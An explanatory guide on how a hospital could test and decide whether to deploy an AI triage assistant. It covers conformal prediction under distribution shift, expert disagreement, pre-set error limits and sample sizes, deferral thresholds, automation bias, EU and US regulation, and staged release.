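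Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can reach it by including the right answer in every familiar case and missing it in every unfamiliar one. If dialect messages are 10% of the traffic, the sets could miss the right advice on all of them and still meet the target.

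Distribution shift breaks the assumption, and the capture rate can then fall far below its target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models for detecting chronic kidney disease met a 90% target on patients from their original dataset. On another hospital's patients, all five had capture rates between 21% and 25%. *KMM-CP* (2026) also reports a loss in predicting the properties of molecules. On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, the capture rate missed its target by an average of 0.4 percentage points when the test molecules were a random sample, and by 18.3 points when their structure differed from that of the earlier molecules.

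It is hard to predict how far reliability will fall. In Lee's pandemic study, the models were trained on records from before February 2020, had their thresholds set on data from February to July, and were tested on data from after July. The target was for 90% of prediction sets to contain the correct answer, but the rate ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks, with drops of 0.1 to 77.1 points. On the worst tasks, the models became more confident as they went wrong, so the size of the sets would have given little warning.

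Lee found that developers can partly predict these drops before deployment by calculating the share of a model's decisions that depends on its most important input. All three drops of more than 70 points occurred in models where that share was above 40%, but so did the smallest drop. The measure also worked much less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree models in the main study, and it is unlikely to help with a language model.

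A known limit on the size of the shift gives a weaker guarantee. *C-GRPO* (2026), published in November, states it for covariate shift:

capture rate ≥ 1 − α − ε − 1/(n + 1)

Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any group of cases. With 199 old cases, a 90% target and ε = 0.2, the guarantee drops to 69.5%. In the paper's experiments, actual rates stayed well above the guaranteed minimum when a small model moved from school math to graduate-level science. A hospital could use the formula only if it had a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to get for free text.

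Another remedy is to recalibrate the system on unlabelled cases from the new setting, using its own guesses as labels. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) reduced the loss of coverage on standard image collections this way, but the prediction sets became larger. That is a problem with only four levels of urgency, because a nurse learns very little from a set that contains three of them.

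### Conformal prediction with a divided panel

The procedure also assumes that each old case has one right answer. If the hospital uses majority votes as labels, the guarantee covers the majority's answer, not an individual doctor's. For the swollen calf, where the panel split 3–2, the procedure records only the 62% that the assistant gave to the emergency department and leaves out the 30% for the answer that two doctors preferred. Across many such cases, this makes the threshold τ too high and the sets too small.

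Stutz and colleagues studied photographs of skin conditions, which dermatologists often disagreed about. They calibrated a system on the majority labels for a capture rate of 72%. The system fell short of that rate by 10% on average when measured against the dermatologists' own labels.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. For the swollen calf, about three draws in five would be "emergency department" and two in five "48 hours". Calibrating on these draws lowers τ and enlarges the sets on contested cases. In the skin study, this closed the gap.

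Drawing several labels per case gives a steadier threshold than drawing one, but ten labels drawn for one patient are not ten exchangeable cases. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the guarantee is therefore 1 − 2α, so a hospital that aims for 90% coverage can be sure of only 80%. The prediction sets also reflect only the range of opinion on the panel that supplied the labels.

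## Deciding whether to put the system into service

The hospital now has error rates for each stratum, a breakdown point and a set of contested cases. These results can support a decision only if the hospital wrote down beforehand what it would accept. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on the project may see a 2% rate of missed emergencies and find reasons to call it tolerable.

### Limits and sample sizes

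Each limit should reflect the harm that the mistake does. For the triage assistant, the limits might be:

| Mistake | Limit | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an emergency patient to wait | 1% | 299 | 773 |
| Giving less urgent advice to a patient who needs a visit within 48 hours | 5% | 59 | 153 |
| Sending a home-care patient to the emergency department | 10% | 29 | 76 |

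Only cases from the stratum in question count. For a limit L and k failures, the number needed is the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance that an assistant with a true error rate of exactly L makes k or fewer mistakes. When k = 0, the formula becomes (1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives the rule of three.

Suppose the hospital tests 300 emergencies. If the assistant misses none, the statistical bound is 1% and it passes. If it misses three, its average error rate is 1%, which matches the limit, but the bound is 2.6% and it fails. To pass with three misses, it would need to be tested on 773 emergencies, which would make its average error rate about 0.4%.

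A small test also fails many good systems:

| Test | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 cases, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 773 cases, up to three allowed | 5% | 46% | 99% |

The hospital has to choose one of these tests in advance. If it starts with 299 cases and extends the test after each failure, to 473, 628 and finally 773 cases, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% will pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

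Testing against several limits doesn't require the correction that testing several thresholds does. If an assistant must pass in every stratum, it still has at most a 5% chance of passing overall when it exceeds the limit in any of them. But requiring a pass in every stratum also makes it more likely that a good assistant will be rejected. One with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

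Before testing chest X-ray software, Sanayei and colleagues set a minimum sensitivity for each kind of image. The lower confidence limit had to exceed 85% for the random images that tested general performance, 80% for critical findings, 70% for unusual ones and 60% for poor-quality images. They calculated that if the product caught 95% of abnormal X-rays, as its developer reported, 37 abnormal images would usually be enough to show that it met the 80% minimum. A 90% minimum would have required 203 images. The product's sensitivity for critical findings was 52.5%, and even the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, 68.5%, was below the 80% minimum.

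The team set a lower minimum for critical findings than for ordinary images because it expected critical findings to be harder. That is questionable, since the difficulty of a case may make a missed finding more excusable but doesn't reduce the harm to the patient.

### Using the same test twice

Suppose the assistant misses three of 300 emergencies, the vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions until it catches those three, and a second run on the same 300 shows no misses. The 1% bound doesn't apply to the second run, because it holds only if nobody used these cases to shape the system. The vendor may have fixed a general weakness or only how the assistant handles those three messages, and we can't tell which from the second run.

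Even changes that don't improve the system can make its test result look better. Suppose a vendor tries 20 sets of instructions, all with a true error rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent. On one set of 300 messages, the best of the 20 will make about eight mistakes on average, an error rate of about 2.8%. In practice, different sets of instructions share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

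The hospital should therefore withhold its test messages from the vendor and draw new ones after each repair. The messages that failed earlier are still worth rerunning, to check that a later change hasn't brought the failures back.

An assistant that is tested repeatedly can eventually pass by chance, even if each test uses new messages. One whose miss rate stays at 1% has a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. A hospital that will allow five attempts can require 99% certainty each time, which takes 459 emergencies without a miss. At 500 emergencies a month, each attempt would use most of a month's emergencies.

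### When to pass a message to a nurse

The right confidence threshold for deferral depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that the assistant's answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a nurse's review. Answering costs (1 − p) × C on average. If the nurse is always right, deferral costs R, so the assistant should answer only when

p > 1 − R/C

Some wrong answers are worse than others, so the confidence threshold should depend on the answer. Suppose an unnecessary emergency visit is as bad as having 20 cases reviewed, and a missed emergency is as bad as having 1,000 reviewed. The assistant should then send a patient to the emergency department only if it is at least 95% confident, and advise against going only if it is at least 99.9% confident. A single threshold of 90% would be too low for both answers.

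Real nurses make mistakes. Let q be the probability of an emergency, and suppose nurses miss 2% of emergencies and send 10% of other patients to the emergency department needlessly. In units of one review, deferral then costs

1 + 0.02 × 1,000q + 0.10 × 20(1 − q) = 3 + 18q

If q is the probability of an emergency, advising against the emergency department has an expected loss of 1,000q, which is lower than the expected loss of referring the patient to a nurse when q is below 0.3%. Sending the patient to the emergency department has an expected loss of 20(1 − q), which is lower than that of the nurse referral when q is above 45%. The second threshold drops from 95% to 45% because a nurse might dismiss a likely emergency, and the resulting loss would be large. With these numbers, an assistant should send the patient straight to the emergency department if it estimates that an emergency is more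 likely than not.

These thresholds assume that the system's confidence is calibrated, which is hard to verify near 100%. To show that answers at around 99.7% confidence are wrong no more than 0.3% of the time, the hospital needs about 1,000 such answers without a mistake. If it can't get that many, nurses may have to check all advice to stay away from the emergency department.

The weight given to each kind of mistake is partly a value judgment, so the hospital should repeat the calculation with a missed emergency weighted ten times more and ten times less. If the rule defers 4,000 messages a month and nurses can review only 2,000, the hospital also has to choose between hiring nurses, accepting more mistakes and limiting what it uses the assistant for.

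### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers often miss an error when they can see the AI's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced group 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, those rates fell to 20% and 45%.

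Explanations may not help users much when a model is biased. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw the model's explanations.

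Both experiments took place outside normal care, and in normal care a doctor could have examined the patient. The reviewers also saw an answer before making their own decision. Hiding the assistant's advice until the nurse has decided is a sensible precaution, because a nurse who has only the patient's message can't copy the assistant's mistake.

Cases that the system defers to a nurse are likely to be harder than average, so the nurse's usual error rate probably underestimates how often they will get these cases wrong. In the study of skin photographs, experienced dermatologists also misclassified most of the images that all five networks had misclassified.

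The hospital therefore needs to test the assistant and the nurses together. In the earlier search for a breakdown point, a warning signal flagged 15 of the 24 wrong answers in a set of 300. If nurses correct all 15, nine errors remain, or 3%, but if they correct only nine, 15 errors remain, or 5%, and the signal is much less useful than it seemed. Once the service is running, the hospital can slip messages with known answers into the queue to check whether the nurses stay alert.

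### A breakdown point inside the operating conditions

Suppose the tests show that the assistant is unreliable when a relative describes the patient's symptoms, and the hospital receives such messages every day. It has four options:

| Option | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted use | Staff or software can exclude the cases at the start | Users ignore the restriction |
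| Defer those cases | Software can recognize them, and nurses have time | The software misses some, or the nurses err |
| Fix and retest | The cause is known and new cases are available | The repair causes other failures |
| Refuse release | Nobody can recognize the cases and the mistakes are grave | Patients lose a service that might have helped |

The app can defer relatives' messages to nurses fairly easily because it can ask who is writing. If relatives write a quarter of 10,000 messages a month, nurses get 2,500 more to read, which adds about 208 hours of work a month at five minutes each.

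Heavy typing errors are harder to recognize reliably. Suppose the assistant confidently answers 750 badly typed messages a month and gets 8% of them, or 60, wrong. Software that diverts 80% of such messages to nurses would reduce those mistakes to 12. This improves the assistant's average error rate, but patients whose badly typed messages aren't diverted still get wrong answers 8% of the time.

A restriction also needs its own test. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes even after the company had restricted where they could drive. Similarly, a hospital that tells parents not to use the assistant for babies should check how many still do.

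A repair is best when the cause is clear, but it may take months, and deferral can protect patients in the meantime. Refusal makes sense when the hospital can't describe the dangerous cases well enough to exclude them. But if the current nurse phone line misses 3% of emergencies, turning down an assistant that misses at most 2% could leave patients worse off. The hospital should measure the phone line before it sets the limits, because measuring it after the assistant fails a test looks like an excuse to approve the assistant anyway.

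### What to do about contested cases

Deferring a contested case to a nurse helps only if the nurse can add information, for example by asking a patient whose leg "feels odd" whether it is swollen. In the case of the swollen calf, the doctors had the relevant facts and still split 3–2, so a nurse would add only one more opinion, and the patient's advice would depend on who was on duty. Deferring every contested case could also take up a lot of nurses' time, since the physicians' panel in *AcuityBench* divided on about a third of the cases it rated.

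Telling patients that experts disagree is honest and lets them apply their own values. It suits choices such as whether to see a doctor this week or next about a harmless but annoying symptom. It is riskier when waiting could be fatal, as with the swollen calf.

With a stated policy, patients in the same situation get the same advice, and the hospital can test whether the assistant follows the policy. The penalties used for the deferral threshold can suggest what the policy should be. Suppose 15% of patients with such a calf have a blood clot, and the hospital counts a clot left for 48 hours as a missed emergency, equivalent to 1,000 reviews. The average penalty for waiting is then 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 reviews per patient. If sending in a patient without a clot counts as 20 reviews, the average penalty for sending everyone in is 0.85 × 20 = 17. The policy should therefore be to send them in,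 although two of the five doctors would disagree.

A policy is usually the best basis for a triage assistant's advice. Where delay is safe, the hospital can add a note about the disagreement. It can reserve deferral for cases that a question or an examination could settle. The hospital should publish the policy under its own name so that patients don't mistake it for a medical consensus.

### What EU law requires

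The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, will require the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to test it before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider will also have to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, use controls where appropriate for risks it can't eliminate, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. A provider that could fix a breakdown should therefore not rely on deferral alone.

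*Article 10*, in the European Commission's edition, requires test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and take account of the place and setting. *Article 15*, in the same edition, requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies.

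None of the three articles gives an error rate or a number of cases, or explains what "free of errors" means when experts disagree about the label.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices.

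Either date could apply to a triage assistant. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which explains part of Annex III, lists systems that prioritize patients in emergency departments without making a clinical assessment. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes draft guidelines that instead place triage software under Annex I if it is a medical device and needs outside certification. An assistant that weighs a patient's symptoms probably falls under Annex I. EU rules on medical devices already cover such products.

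The guidelines were still a draft on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In the draft, the Commission takes the view that involving a person in the decision does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk.

A system already in service when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a vendor could gain the exemption by launching early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

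### What the US rules and guidance say

In the United States, most of the detail is in documents that bind nobody:

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision-support software is not a medical device | Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Law |
| How the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads that section | Guidance, January 2026 | Final, not binding |
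| Plans for changing an AI device after release | Guidance, August 2025 | Final, not binding |
| Testing and monitoring AI-enabled devices | Guidance, January 2025 | Draft |
| Devices that use generative AI | Discussion paper, August 2026 | Not guidance |

Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that the law excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. An assistant that advises nurses might qualify for this exclusion, but one that advises patients directly can't. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on the exclusion no longer discusses automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The experiments with radiologists and clinicians suggest that hospitals should still test for this bias.

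The FDA's 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that a maker explain how it established the reference standard, meaning the source of the reference labels, and how uncertain that standard is. If clinicians supplied the labels, the maker should also explain how much their labels varied. The draft also recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients as well as overall. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes an expectation that developers validate performance across representative populations and watch for drift after release.

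This draft addresses disagreement between experts more directly than the three EU articles do, but it is labelled "Not for implementation". It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) gives recommendations for plans in which a maker states in advance what it will modify and how it will assess each modification. A hospital could ask its vendor for the same kind of plan to cover repairs, with a fresh test set for every change.

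### Can a test before release justify the decision?

Some regulators and developers doubt that testing before release can be relied on much for generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) warned that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI devices, DHInsights reports. These devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to MedTech Dive.

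The FDA paper therefore suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on how doctors are trained. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the assessment would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, and monitoring would continue after release. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the paper also raises the possibility of tighter controls on functions that patients use directly, because patients are less able to recognize errors.

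Other evidence supports staged release, in which a hospital gives the system to a small group of patients first and expands its use if the results are good. People using chatbots did much worse than the models' own scores suggested. OpenAI's largest forecasting errors in Deployment Simulation came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Silent running removes many such differences but can't show what patients do with the advice.

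One reason to rely on prior tests is that a missed emergency in a test harms nobody, while one in a staged release may kill a patient. Tests also gather evidence on rare cases much faster. If 5% of the hospital's patients get the assistant first, they will send about 500 messages a month, of which 25 are emergencies. Collecting the 299 emergencies needed for the 1% limit would take a year, while an enriched test can supply them at once.

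Monitoring can also miss failures. At full scale, with a 1% miss rate, about five missed emergencies a month would be among some 9,500 less urgent replies. A doctor who rereads 500 of those replies at random has only a 23% chance of finding at least one. The hospital would do better to check which patients went to an emergency department within a few days, although it may not hear about those who went elsewhere.

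A test before deployment can be enough to justify refusing to release a system. It can also provide much of the case for release when the task is narrow, the inputs are predictable and the test covers the whole workflow, as with software that only reorders a radiologist's queue. For an assistant that holds conversations with patients, passing the test should justify only a limited first stage of deployment. EU law takes a similar approach to evidence by requiring testing before release, allowing tests in real-world conditions, and requiring providers to use monitoring data to reassess the risks.

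A staged release needs its own limits, set in advance. The hospital might pause the assistant if it misses two or more of the first 100 emergencies. If the true miss rate is 5%, this rule has a 96% chance of pausing it. If the rate is 1%, the chance is still 26%, which is acceptable when a pause only sends messages back to nurses.

The hospital also needs to know when the system changes. Many vendors build on another company's language model, and the FDA paper raises the question of monitoring that model too. If the model changes, the earlier test results are for a system that is no longer in service, so the contract should require enough notice for the hospital to test again.
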